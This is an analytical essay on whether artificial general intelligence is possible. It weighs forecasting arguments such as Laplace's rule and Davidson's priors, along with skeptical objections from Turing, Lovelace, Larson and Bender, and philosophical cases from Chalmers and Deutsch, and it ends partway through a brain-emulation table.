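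Another historical argument draws on past comparisons of the mind to machines rather than on failed forecasts. Descartes compared the nerves to the water pipes that worked the fountains in royal gardens. Later writers compared the mind to clockwork, the nerves to telegraph wires and the brain to a telephone exchange, and people now compare it to a computer. The argument is that people always liken the mind to the most impressive machine of their day and always turn out to be wrong, so they will be wrong about the computer too.

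This is a sound warning against taking the comparison literally. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, gave a similar one in 1961, in remarks that Muehlhauser quotes. He said that a computer's wiring was precise and a single bad connection could ruin its work, while the brain's wiring looked rather random and the brain kept working when many of its parts failed. Computers also did one small operation at a time, while a large fraction of the brain was active at once. Shannon still thought that if the brain is a machine, a computer with enough memory could in principle imitate it exactly, though perhaps very slowly. Someone would first have to describe the brain in complete detail, which nobody could do.

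That claim doesn't require the brain to be like a computer. A computer can imitate a clock or a telephone exchange without resembling either. That ability is what matters here, and the earlier machines lacked it. Shannon overstated it when he said that a computer can imitate any other machine, because Turing's result, as Copeland stresses, covers only other Turing machines. So whether a computer can imitate a brain depends on what brains do, which we can't learn from a list of old comparisons.

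### Counting the failures

We still have to consider the seventy years without AGI, apart from what anyone promised. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for cases like this. Suppose the chance of success is unknown but the same each year, and that at the start every value from 0 to 1 seems equally likely. Laplace showed that we should then estimate the chance as if we had seen one extra success and one extra failure. Adding these to the 70 years without AGI from 1956 to 2026 gives one success in 72 tries, so the estimated chance of AGI in the next year is 1/72.

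The chance of another failure is 71/72. If that happens, the chance of failing again the year after is 72/73, and so on. When these fractions are multiplied, most of the numbers cancel, so the chance of *m* more years without success is 71/(71 + *m*). This falls to one half when *m* is 71, so Laplace's rule gives an even chance of AGI by 2097.

The rule takes it for granted that AGI is possible. To drop that assumption, imagine someone in 1956 who thinks there is a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, and who otherwise reasons as Laplace did. If AGI is impossible, 70 failures in a row are certain. If it is possible, their probability is 1/71. Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new probability that AGI is impossible:

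0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/71) ≈ 0.89

Seventy years of failure have raised 10% to 89%, and a skeptic could hardly ask for more.

The weak point is what this person means by "possible". Davidson (2021) points out in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* that Laplace's starting point implies a 50% chance of success on the first try. The person in 1956 must therefore believe that AGI, if it is possible at all, has a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a ten-in-eleven chance of arriving within ten years, which even Simon did not believe.

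Someone who thinks that AGI, if possible, is very hard could reasonably start with a Beta(1,300) distribution, which allows for any yearly chance of success but makes very small ones by far the most likely. It gives an even chance of success within the first 300 years. In general, if a distribution of this kind gives an even chance within the first *b* years, the probability of 70 straight failures is *b*/(*b* + 70). With *b* = 300, this is 300/370, or 81%, so the failures are what this person expected, and the probability that AGI is impossible rises only from 10% to 12%. The distribution puts the chance of success in the first year at 1 in 301, almost the same as Davidson's central figure of 1 in 300.

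| If AGI is possible, there is an even chance of it within the first | Chance of 70 failures if AGI is possible | Chance that AGI is impossible, up from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.4% | 89% |
| 20 years | 22% | 33% |
| 100 years | 59% | 16% |
| 300 years | 81% | 12% |
| 1,000 years | 93% | 11% |

The second line is roughly Simon's position. Someone who shared his optimism in 1956 should by now be much more worried that machine intelligence is impossible, though still not convinced. People who expected the work to take centuries have learned very little from the first seventy years about whether it can be done.

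The same arithmetic applies to the charge that believers keep moving the date. Someone following Laplace's rule in 1976 would have given AGI an even chance of arriving within 21 years, and today would give it an even chance within 71. So a reasonable person with nothing else to go on would keep postponing the date, and would predict a longer wait each time. The most popular forecast, however, has stayed at around twenty years ahead, which should make us suspicious. People can justify a constant forecast only if they have seen progress, which a count of failures doesn't measure.

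### What a count of failures leaves out

Simon's forecast about chess shows how counting failed years can leave out evidence of progress. No computer became world champion in 1967, or for a long time afterward. By the end of 1996, anyone counting from his talk would have recorded 39 failed years, and Laplace's rule would have given a computer a 1 in 41 chance of succeeding the following year. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. People who had followed the games were much less surprised, because they had watched programs improve. Lighthill had already rated the programs as experienced amateurs in the early 1970s.

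Progress toward one goal may not be progress toward another. Some early researchers thought a program that mastered chess would have captured the core of human intelligence. But Deep Blue mastered chess by examining some 200 million positions a second, and it could do nothing else. A 1982 magazine article that Muehlhauser quotes calls this kind of mistake the "first-step fallacy", in which people get a simple program to work and suppose they are on the way to a machine that thinks. So partial successes should count for something, but how much depends on whether the same method can be extended to other tasks.

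It also matters why attempts failed, and Lighthill's best point was his explanation. He blamed the "combinatorial explosion", the way possibilities multiply as a problem grows. If a program has ten options at each step, looking ten steps ahead means checking ten billion sequences, and a computer ten times as fast can look only one step further. John McCarthy, another founder of the field, answered in his *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”* that researchers had known about the explosion from the beginning and that much of their work was finding ways to reduce it. He conceded that some of them had been briefly over-optimistic. They had devised general schemes for solving problems, believed that any knowledge would fit into them, and published dates on that basis, but the schemes were wrong. McCarthy expected more schemes to follow and thought one would most likely work eventually.

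If he was right about the cause, the failures are mainly evidence against particular methods. They still count a little against the whole enterprise, since we would see a long run of failed methods if no method could work, though we would also see one if a working method were hard to find.

A year of AI research in 1960 involved far fewer people and much weaker computers than a year does now, so it seems odd to count them as equal attempts. Davidson tries to correct for this. He imagines someone isolated since 1956 who has received only annual reports of how much effort researchers have put in and whether they have built AGI. That person could count each calendar year as an attempt, or could count each fixed percentage increase in the total work done by researchers, or in the computing power behind the largest systems. Both have been growing fast, so the coming years contain unusually many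 attempts if the person counts these increases. With Davidson's central assumptions, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 4% if the person counts years, 8% if they count researchers' work and 15% if they count computing power.

Davidson then combines these methods, assigns an initial 10% probability to AGI being impossible, and estimates the probability of AGI at 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other assumptions that he finds plausible give from 1% to 18% for 2036. He published these figures in 2021 and deliberately ignored what any machine can do, so they are a starting point for a forecast. His method also implies that, if more resources mean more attempts, ten years of failure with vast resources will be stronger evidence against AGI than ten years of failure in the 1970s was.

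A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a guide to Davidson's model, calls the whole approach "useless" because nobody can say what the "first trial" of AGI was or what chance it had. The objection has some force, since the model's result depends mostly on the first-trial chance, and Davidson admits that his choice of it is highly subjective. He replies to a similar worry that nobody has to believe in literal trials. The mathematics describes how someone spreads their expectations over the total effort needed, and a person can have a view about whether AGI was likely to take thirty years or three hundred without treating 1956 as a random trial. The model makes sense on this reading, but its result is only as good as that original view.

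### Dates and possibility

The record is a reason to distrust anyone who is very sure when AGI will arrive. Someone who started from the Beta(1,300) distribution and has updated only on the years that have passed without AGI should now give it about a 0.5% chance of arriving within two years. Brockman is far more confident, so he has to rely on what OpenAI's systems can do. The same person should give AGI about a 1.6% chance of arriving by the end of 2032, while Bouchard gives it less than 0.1%. Bouchard therefore needs the argument about how slowly present systems learn, because the missed deadlines alone don't justify so low a figure. Davidson makes the general point that anyone whose estimate for 2036 is below about 5% must have expected, before AI research began, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

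Suppose that in 1956 someone assigned a 10% probability to the view that AGI is impossible, 45% to the view that it had an even chance of arriving within 20 years, and 45% to the same view with 300 years instead of 20. After 70 years without AGI, the 20-year view falls to 18%, the impossibility view rises to 18%, and the 300-year view rises to 65%. Most of the probability that the optimistic view loses goes to the view that AGI is possible but hard.

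A skeptic can correctly reply that 18% is nearly twice 10%, and that another century of failure would raise the 18% further. Still, a count of failures is a poor way to tell the impossible from the difficult. By 1900 inventors had been failing for centuries to build powered flying machines and perpetual motion machines. Anyone who gave up on both because of those failures was right about perpetual motion only by luck. Physicists had a better reason to reject it, since a machine that does work forever without fuel would violate the conservation of energy, while no such law ruled out powered flight.

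## Do our ignorance of the mind and the faults of present machines count against it?

Skeptics who can't cite a law that rules out machine intelligence, as the conservation of energy rules out perpetual motion, often argue from our ignorance of the mind. They say that nobody can build a mind because nobody understands one. Or they point to present machines, which make mistakes that no sensible person would make. Both arguments are as old as the field, and Turing addressed them in 1950, when only a few electronic computers existed.

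### Turing's list

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Then a machine takes the man's place. The game tests performance, and the machine has played as well as the man if the interrogator is wrong as often as before. Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer would play well enough that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes.

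Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments, and spent much of his paper answering nine objections. His friend Robin Gandy, whom Jack Copeland quotes in an introduction to the paper, said that Turing meant the paper less as philosophy than as propaganda.

| Objection | What machines supposedly lack | What they will therefore fail to do |
|---|---|---|
| Theological | An immortal soul | Think, though no task is named |
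| "Heads in the sand" | Nothing named | Nothing named |
| Mathematical | Freedom from the limits of formal logic | Answer certain yes-or-no questions |
| Consciousness | Feelings | Nothing an observer could see |
| Various disabilities | Nothing named | A long list, from humor to learning |
| Lady Lovelace's | The power to originate | Anything we don't know how to order |
| Continuity in the nervous system | Smoothly varying signals | Behave as a nervous system does |
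| Informality of behavior | Freedom from fixed rules | Cope where no rule applies |
| Extrasensory perception | Telepathy and the like | Guess hidden cards |

The "heads in the sand" objection and the argument from disabilities are general doubts, because neither identifies a feature that machines must lack. The other objections are attempts to identify a specific barrier. Lovelace's is a borderline case, since saying that machines originate nothing because they lack the power to originate gives no reason.

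Turing answered the theological objection by saying that God could surely give a soul to an elephant with a good enough brain, and so to a machine. The heads-in-the-sand objection is that thinking machines would be too dreadful, so we should hope they can't exist. Turing thought people who felt this way needed consolation more than refutation. The mathematical objection relies on the limits that Gödel's theorem and similar results place on machines. He answered that nobody had proved that people are free of the same limits.

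The argument from consciousness came from the brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt". Turing replied that, on the strictest version of this view, the only way to know that something thinks is to be it, so none of us could be sure that anyone else thinks. He also imagined an oral exam in which the machine defends its sonnet. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. "A winter's day" would scan, but the machine says that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. Jefferson could still insist that the machine felt nothing, and he might be right, but he would have conceded that it can write poetry and discuss it.

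Turing agreed that consciousness is mysterious, but he didn't think we had to solve the mystery before finding out how well a machine could play the imitation game.

### "A machine will never do X"

People who accept all this often still object that a machine will never be kind, have a sense of humor, fall in love, learn from experience, use words properly, or enjoy strawberries and cream. Turing remarked that they usually offered no support for these claims. He thought they had seen thousands of machines that were ugly, built for one narrow job, and useless for a slightly different one, and had concluded, mostly without noticing, that machines must be like this.

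This is induction, which is reasonable unless all the examples are alike in some way that matters. Turing compared the man to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. The machines the man had seen had almost no memory (until shortly before 1950 even a thousand digits of storage was rare), and Turing thought this explained why they did so few things. The man could have looked at another thousand machines with tiny memories without learning what a large memory makes possible.

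The complaint that machines cannot make mistakes shows how badly generalizing from present machines can go wrong. Critics thought the interrogator would unmask the machine by its perfect arithmetic. Turing answered that the machine could make errors on purpose. He also distinguished malfunctions from false conclusions, and pointed out that any machine that generalizes from experience will sometimes reach false conclusions. Infallibility seemed part of the nature of machines in 1950, but critics now complain that chatbots make too many mistakes, and unreliability seems inherent instead.

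Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, gives a recent version. He is an artist who looks for glitches in AI systems, and he finds the machine "fragile, not robust" and "hopelessly stupid". That is good evidence for his main worry, that people will trust brittle systems with jobs they can't do, but much weaker evidence about machines that nobody has built yet. To make it stronger, a skeptic would have to show that some fault persists when engineers change the size, training and design of the system. We would then have some reason to blame the fault on the system's being a machine.

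### Lovelace and the machine that originates nothing

Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer, in the nineteenth century but never finished it. Ada Lovelace wrote that it had "no pretensions" to originate anything and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Bender's encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes more of the passage as an early warning against hype. Lovelace added that the Engine could follow an analysis but couldn't anticipate new truths. But she expected it to help science indirectly, because people who recast mathematics for a machine would come to see the subject differently.

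Turing agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Ada Lovelace was describing the machines of her day. She had no evidence that the Analytical Engine could originate anything, but that doesn't show that no machine could. Turing added that the Engine was a universal computer, so if any digital computer can originate something, the Engine could have too, given enough storage and speed.

Lovelace's remark is true if it means that what a machine does follows from its program and its inputs. But a machine can produce things its programmers don't know, although people usually take the remark to deny this. Deep Blue's programmers told it how to search for moves, but they could not have beaten Kasparov themselves. Turing blamed the confusion on the assumption that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees all its consequences. If that were so, everyone who had learned the axioms of geometry would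 know every theorem.

Some critics said instead that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing replied that machines surprised him all the time, mainly because he did his calculations carelessly. This is a weak answer, since dice surprise us too. He had a better reply to the claim that machines never do anything "really new", asking who can be certain that his own original work did not grow from a seed his teachers planted. A critic who still objects should say what would count as new, such as a proof that mathematicians value and had not found, and then see whether machines produce it.

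Turing's main answer was that we could build machines that learn. He estimated that sixty people, each writing a thousand digits of program a day as he did, would need fifty years to program an adult mind. He suggested writing a program like a child's mind instead and educating it, partly with rewards and punishments. The teacher would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside the machine, so the machine could hardly be doing only what its teacher knew how to tell it to do.

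### Nerves, traffic lights and telepathy

A digital computer passes through separate states, while a nervous system varies smoothly, and a small error in the size of one nerve impulse may make a large difference later. Turing granted this and gave the example of a simpler smooth machine, the differential analyzer, which was used for some kinds of calculation. Asked for the value of π, it gives something close to 3.14. A digital computer can't predict its exact answer, but it can choose at random among values from 3.12 to 3.16, giving 3.14 more than half the time. An interrogator would then find it very hard to tell the two machines apart. So a computer can play the game well by saying the sort of thing a brain might say, even if it can't say exactly what a particular brain would have said.

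The next objection is that nobody can write rules of conduct for every situation. We stop at red lights and go at green ones, but we may have no rule for when both come on together. Some people inferred from this that human beings can't be machines. The inference is invalid, because even if everyone who lived by a complete rule book were a machine, people without one might be machines as well. They might obey laws of nature without following any rules they could state.

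Our failure to find laws behind human behavior is poor evidence that there aren't any. Turing made this point with a small program he had written for the computer at Manchester. It answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict its next reply from the earlier ones. The program followed exact rules, but nobody could discover them by watching it.

Turing took the last objection, from telepathy, seriously because he believed that the statistical evidence for telepathy was "overwhelming". A telepath might correctly name the suit of a hidden card 130 times in 400, while a machine guessing at random would be right about 100 times. He proposed putting the players in a "telepathy-proof room". This objection leads to the clearest prediction of any on the list, but it fails because later experimenters could not reproduce the evidence for telepathy.

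### Can we build what we do not understand?

Erik Larson, a programmer with training in philosophy, makes the most careful recent case from ignorance in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). William Dembski reviews the book enthusiastically in Mind Matters' *Artificial Intelligence*. By Dembski's account, Larson argues that we have no grounds for thinking AGI inevitable, because nobody has a theory of what it would be for a machine to have a mental life, but he does not say that AGI is impossible. He compares researchers to a drunk who dropped his keys in the dark and looks for them under the lamppost because that's where the light is, except that in the researchers' case there may not be any keys.

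Larson's main example is abduction, or reasoning to the best explanation. Suppose you come home to a broken window and find a baseball on the carpet. You conclude that some children have been playing outside. You can't deduce this from what you see, and you aren't generalizing from a run of cases. An unlimited number of other explanations would fit, and you somehow ignore nearly all of them. Larson holds that no combination of deduction and induction reproduces this ability, and that nobody has any idea how to program it.

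As an argument against inevitability this is reasonable. To turn it into an argument against possibility, we would have to add that people can't build what they don't understand, and there are good counterexamples to that:

- Evolution produced human intelligence, abduction included, with no theory of anything.
- Farmers bred better cattle and wheat for thousands of years before anyone knew what a gene was.
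- Engineers train a neural network by adjusting its internal numbers, over and over, so that its outputs improve. They understand the adjusting, but they often can't say how the finished network does its job.

Bender and Koller (2020), who are critical of AI hype, agree in *Climbing towards NLU* that researchers do not fully understand what language models represent. Turing had already compared training machines to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection. He hoped training would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a way to fix it.

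These examples show that the lack of a theory is not enough to rule out AGI, but they don't show that AGI is possible. Evolution had billions of years and worked in living tissue. Breeders started with animals that already functioned. Networks can do many things that nobody knows how to program by hand, but Larson doubts that further progress of this kind will lead to general intelligence.

Bender makes better use of our ignorance. If developers can't explain how a system gets its right answers, she argues, their claims about its abilities rest on a limited set of test questions, and it might fail on others. This is a reason to be careful about saying what we have built, but someone could still build an AGI without being able to prove that it was one.

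### "It only predicts text"

Engineers train language models largely by having them predict the next word in enormous amounts of text. Many skeptics think such training cannot produce intelligence. Bender and Koller support this view with a thought experiment set on two desert islands.

Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and talk by telegraph through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict how B will reply to A. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. As long as A only wants to chat, she notices nothing. Later she sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B's version turned out. The octopus has no idea what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so it sends the sort of compliment that B used to send. Finally, a bear attacks A, and she begs for help making a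 weapon from a few sticks, which the octopus can't give.

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers use them to communicate. They argue that a learner given only the expressions can't learn this relation, however many it is given. They add that a system trained only on the text of computer programs would not be able to run one, and that a system trained on English text and a separate set of unlabeled photographs could not count the jumping dogs in a picture.

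This fully counts as a specific barrier, but only for machines trained purely on form, meaning the marks or sounds of language. Bender and Koller accept that photographs paired with text could supply some meaning, as could tests that state what a piece of code should output. They also allow that language models may become parts of a system that does understand. Many current chatbots also learn from pictures and from people who rate their answers, so the argument may not apply to them, let alone to every possible machine.

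The argument is also weaker than it looks for systems trained on text alone. Bender and Koller say the octopus would have to memorize infinitely many replies to keep up the pretense, but it wouldn't if it could learn general rules. A system could memorize what comes after "4,817 × 362 =", but it will predict the answers to such sums much better if it learns to multiply. Predicting text well may therefore take considerable ability. People also learn a lot from words about things they have never seen. Someone who has only read about bears can give sound advice about them, though Bender and Koller could fairly reply that this person has direct experience of related things, such as sticks and dogs. When they gave A's plea to the language model GPT-2 in 2019, it produced the reply, "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots do better, but that doesn't show whether the improvement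 comes from text or from the rest of their training.

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They describe a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together" bits of language according to how likely they are to combine, "without any reference to meaning". Readers supply the meaning themselves, because they are used to language that comes from a person. This description rules out surprisingly little that a machine might do. Bender, Gebru and colleagues say that a model has no understanding, intentions or model of the world, but they allow that it may handle language well enough to "cheat" its way through tests of understanding, so a parrot in their sense might do a great many jobs. They are mostly worried about bias, wasted research effort and people who trust text that nobody is accountable for.

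Bender claims even less in her 2026 article. She repeats her complaint about the name "AI", and says that chatbots still manipulate only linguistic form and that the field's founders merely assumed that learning and intelligence are computable. The last point is fair, because the founders did call this a conjecture. But an unproved conjecture may be true, and Bender names no task that must remain beyond machines. Her octopus argument is therefore her strongest on whether machine intelligence is possible, and her later arguments are closer to general doubt.

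### Moving the bar

Turing noticed that describing how a machine could do something on the skeptics' list rarely impressed them, because they thought any mechanical method "really rather base". He compared the mind to an onion. Whenever we explain a mental operation mechanically, we say that it isn't the real mind and peel it off. We may eventually reach the real mind, or we may find that the last skin has nothing in it. AI researchers have often complained similarly that skeptics treat a task as proof of intelligence until a machine does it, and then deny that it ever was.

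A skeptic who rejects every test once a machine passes it holds a view that no machine's success could count against. But sometimes a machine's success does show that a test was bad. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist with a few simple rules. If someone typed "You hate me", it might ask what made them think so. Weizenbaum's secretary was using it when she asked him to leave the room so that he wouldn't see her conversation. In 1950 holding a conversation had looked like an excellent sign of thought, and ELIZA gave people a good reason to change their minds.

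Eugene Goostman, a later chatbot, posed as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy and fooled a third of the judges in five-minute conversations, largely through sarcasm and changes of subject. That result roughly matches Turing's prediction, but it does not show that Goostman was intelligent.

One way to tell a fair revision from an excuse is to change the test slightly. Bender and Koller describe an experiment by Niven and Kao on BERT, a Google language model that had done remarkably well on a test of reasoning about arguments. Niven and Kao added versions of the questions with one part negated, so that particular words no longer gave away the answer. BERT's performance fell to chance, which showed that the original test could be passed by relying on those words. If a machine also passes the altered versions, and the skeptic can only object that its method is lowly, the objection is an excuse.

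Bender and Koller come close to changing the standard for understanding. They discuss programs that learn to translate without ever seeing a matched pair of texts. If these became as accurate as ordinary translation programs, they write, this would seem to contradict their claim that meaning can't be learned from form. They then suggest that accurate translation may not require understanding. It is to their credit that they said this in advance. But if they rely on it, good translation no longer counts as evidence of understanding, and their theory gives us no reason to expect machines to translate badly.

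Larson makes a similar complaint about the other side. He says that AI researchers replace the hard problems with easier ones, such as chess, and then count the solutions as progress toward AGI. The example of Deep Blue supports his complaint, and believers who once treated chess as a test of intelligence have also had to change their standard.

### Machines larger than people

*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), an April Fools' Day joke, offered seven arguments that no machine could ever be larger than a human being. Cranes and many other machines are larger than people, so if an argument against intelligent machines works equally well against large ones, it must contain a mistake.

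The argument from ignorance fails this check in its simplest form. Garfinkel and colleagues parody it by arguing that we will never build anything bigger than an adult human, because biologists can't fully explain how a fertilized egg grows into one. A skeptic may reply that we understand size even if we don't understand growth, whereas we don't understand intelligence at all. This difference is real, but the reply depends on the premise that nobody can build what they don't understand, and trained networks already cast doubt on that.

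Jefferson's argument is no stronger as an argument about performance. The parody argues that no machine will ever be *truly* large, because none will ever be "larger than life" or "living large". That may be true, but a crane can still lift a piano. Lovelace's objection isn't among the parody's seven arguments, but the equivalent would be that people can't put more size into a machine than they have themselves. This is false, because shipbuilders regularly build ships larger than themselves.

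Garfinkel and colleagues also ask what "human-level largeness" could mean, since we might measure height, weight, volume or infinitely many other things. The choice of measure hardly matters for a crane, which is larger than us on all the usual ones. It matters more for AI systems that are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. The vagueness of "human-level" is therefore a good reason to question an announcement that AGI has arrived, but it gives little support to the claim that AGI is impossible.

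Another of the seven arguments is that belief in giant machines comes from our ancestors' fear of large rivals, and is therefore false. Salvaggio does something similar when he likens a conference on AGI to a church service for someone else's faith. So does Turing, who suspected that intellectuals like to think machines can't match them because they value thinking so highly. Like other theories about motives, these don't show whether such machines are possible.

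The octopus argument passes the check because it depends on particular facts about language and training data that have no counterpart for size. The parody also doesn't apply to people who merely think that AGI is a long way off. In a footnote, Garfinkel and colleagues explain that many academics who worry about supersized machines already accept that these machines are unlikely to arrive soon, but think it worth preparing for unlikely events, as people do when they wear seatbelts.

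The forum post *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* calls the parody "pretty accurate" as a picture of the arguments against AI its author has seen. It may well be, but a parody can only show that an argument is bad. Garfinkel and colleagues know that large machines are possible because they have seen some, but believers in AGI need some other reason to think it possible.

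## Why think machine intelligence is possible at all?

The usual reason for thinking AGI possible is that people are intelligent and seem to consist of the same matter as everything else. But "brains are physical, so machines can be intelligent" skips several steps, and skeptics disagree about which step fails. With the steps filled in, the argument runs:

1. People have general intelligence.
2. A physical process produces it.
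3. A machine can carry out whatever matters in that process, or do something else that performs as well.
4. People can find a design for such a machine.
5. Finding the design and running the machine would take no more resources than people can obtain.
6. So people can build AGI.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rules AGI out has to reject at least one of them.

| Premise | Who rejects it |
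|---|---|
| People have general intelligence | Those who think "general intelligence" names no real or well-defined property |
| A physical process produces it | Dualists, who think an immaterial mind or soul does part of the work |
| A machine can do what matters, or perform as well | Those who think no computer can follow what the brain does, or that intelligence needs a living body |
| People can find a design | Those who think the brain is too complex for anyone to model |
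| The resources are obtainable | Those who think the problem is intractable, so that its cost grows too fast with its size |

The last three premises would be enough on their own to give the conclusion. The claims that people have general intelligence and that a physical process produces it are evidence that a machine could have it too. To reject the conclusion, a dualist therefore has to claim both that the mind is immaterial and that nothing physical could perform as well. Deep Blue beat Kasparov without doing what his brain did, and a machine might likewise match the performance of a soul without having one. Denying that people have general intelligence isn't enough either, because a machine might still learn every intellectual task that people can learn, whatever we call that ability.

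### Chalmers's two arguments

The philosopher David Chalmers gives two well-known arguments for human-level AI, meaning a system at least as intelligent as an average human. One is the emulation argument in *The Singularity* (Chalmers 2010), which reasons that the human brain is a machine, that we will be able to emulate it before long (within centuries), and that if we emulate it, there will be AI. A machine here is a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact according to laws, as the parts of every other organ seem to do. Emulating the brain means simulating its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behavior.

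The claim about our future capacity needs the most support, because it combines the last three premises of the numbered argument. Chalmers argues that we can simulate microphysical processes as closely as we like, and so could emulate any machine. This is at best a reason to think that a computer with unlimited time and memory could emulate any machine. To conclude that people will be able to do so within centuries, he relies on the general progress of science, which he thinks shows no sign of a limit. It is reasonable to expect that progress to continue, but this expectation is much less secure than the claim about physics.

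Philosophers have objected to each step of the argument. J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem that people are more sophisticated than any machine, and Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose argued that no computational machine can emulate human thought. Chalmers answers that an AI need not be an ordinary computer. Penrose thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, but he allows that these processes are mechanical, and if so, we might build a device that uses them. Dreyfus denied that the brain works by following rules for manipulating symbols, but allowed that it might work like a neural network. John Searle and Ned Block argued that an emulation of a brain might have no mind. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence by behavior alone, as we must when the question is about performance.

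Chalmers thinks the most important remaining objection is that something non-mechanical affects the brain and that no machine could imitate it. He has some sympathy for dualism about consciousness but sees little evidence for the stronger kind this objection requires, though he does not consider the matter entirely settled.

Chalmers's other argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence, so we can too before long. We should be faster than evolution because we have some foresight and it had none. He suggests adding "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to the claim about evolution, which makes clear that people who believe in divine help will reject it.

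A less obvious weakness is that our evolution may have been lucky. If intelligence evolved on only one planet in a trillion, its inhabitants would still look back and find that evolution had produced them, so our own existence tells us little about how easily intelligence evolves. Crows and octopuses evolved their cleverness separately, which suggests that part of the way to human intelligence was not a fluke, though it doesn't show this for abilities they lack, such as algebra. But luck bears only on how hard it is to find a design. However improbable our evolution was, it produced a generally intelligent arrangement of matter, and we have working examples to study, which evolution did not.

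The conclusion of both arguments is that there will be AI "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a ban. Chalmers also lists obstacles to a later step, from slightly superhuman machines to vastly superhuman ones. Intelligence may have an upper limit, more intelligent systems may not be better designers, or returns may diminish. If a 10% gain in intelligence allowed only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, the total gain would never exceed about 21%. Such diminishing returns would weaken the case for superintelligence, but not the case for AGI.

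### Can a computer follow physics?

Turing's thesis covers only what a clerk can work out by rote, so it doesn't support Chalmers's claim that we can simulate any physical process. In 1985 David Deutsch proposed a physical version of the thesis, now usually called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. It holds that a universal computing machine, operating by finite means, can perfectly simulate every finitely realizable physical system. An ordinary Turing machine can't perfectly simulate quantum systems, whose states form a continuum, so Deutsch described a universal quantum computer that could.

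Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, set out the argument that physicalists build on this principle. The brain is a finitely realizable physical system. It changes according to physical laws, and in quantum mechanics the state of an isolated system after a time *t* is its starting state transformed by

*U*(*t*) = *e*^(−*iHt*/*ħ*)

where *H* describes the system's energies and forces, *i* is the square root of −1, and *ħ* is a constant of nature. So, if Deutsch is right, a quantum computer can simulate a brain as precisely as anyone likes. Landgrebe and Smith reply that nobody could ever obtain *H* and the starting state for a brain, which is an objection to finding the design and not to Deutsch's principle.

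The principle is a conjecture about physics, not a theorem. The main evidence for it is that computers seem able to work out the consequences of the laws physicists have confirmed so far. A single physical process that no computer could simulate would refute it, and Penrose thinks one occurs in the brain.

The case for AGI can rest on a much weaker claim than Deutsch's principle. The claim need only cover brains, not every physical system, and the simulation need not be perfect. Brains are warm and noisy, their neurons sometimes die, and coffee alters their chemistry, yet people remain intelligent. General intelligence therefore can't depend on the exact position of every particle. An emulation that differed from the original brain no more than a healthy brain changes from day to day should still be able to do what people do.

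### What the universal approximation theorem proves

Believers in AGI sometimes appeal to a theorem about neural networks instead. The simplest useful network takes a list of numbers *x* and computes

*g*(*x*) = *C*·σ(*Ax* + *b*)

It multiplies the inputs by a table of weights *A* and adds the offsets *b*. It then passes each result through a fixed curve σ and adds up the outputs, weighted by *C*. George Cybenko, and independently Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, proved in 1989 that networks of this kind are universal approximators. The usual modern statement is that, for any continuous function on a closed and bounded region and any margin of error above zero, some network of this form stays within that margin of the function everywhere in the region, as long as σ is not a polynomial. A polynomial won't work because adding up quadratic curves, for instance, only gives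 another quadratic curve.

For example, if σ is flat below zero and rises in a straight line above it, each unit in the network can add one bend, so the network's output is a chain of straight segments. Five equal segments are enough to trace *y* = *x*² from 0 to 1 with an error of at most 0.01, and fifty reduce the error to 0.0001.

If intelligent behavior is a continuous function from inputs to outputs, and the inputs stay within bounds, then by the universal approximation theorem some neural network can approximate it as closely as we like. But an enormous lookup table could do much the same, and nobody thinks this makes AGI easy. The theorem puts no practical limit on the size of the network. A grid that divides each input's range into five parts has almost ten million cells for just ten inputs, and a photograph has millions of inputs. Landgrebe and Smith point out that the theorem also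 doesn't show that training on a finite amount of data will find the right weights, and they doubt that human behavior is a fixed function at all. They accept that networks have the capacity to represent what is needed, but the theorem adds nothing beyond that to the case for AGI.

### How far emulation has come

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) uses "emulation" more strictly than Chalmers does. It defines a simulation as matching a system's outputs, and an emulation as matching them by reproducing the causes inside the system. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style, but it would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out. An emulation of the writer's brain would remember it or report that the memory was gone. An AGI need not emulate anyone's brain, but progress on emulation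 directly tests whether people can copy what a brain does.

| Animal | Neurons | Share of wiring mapped | What models do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | All | Crawl toward a chemical |
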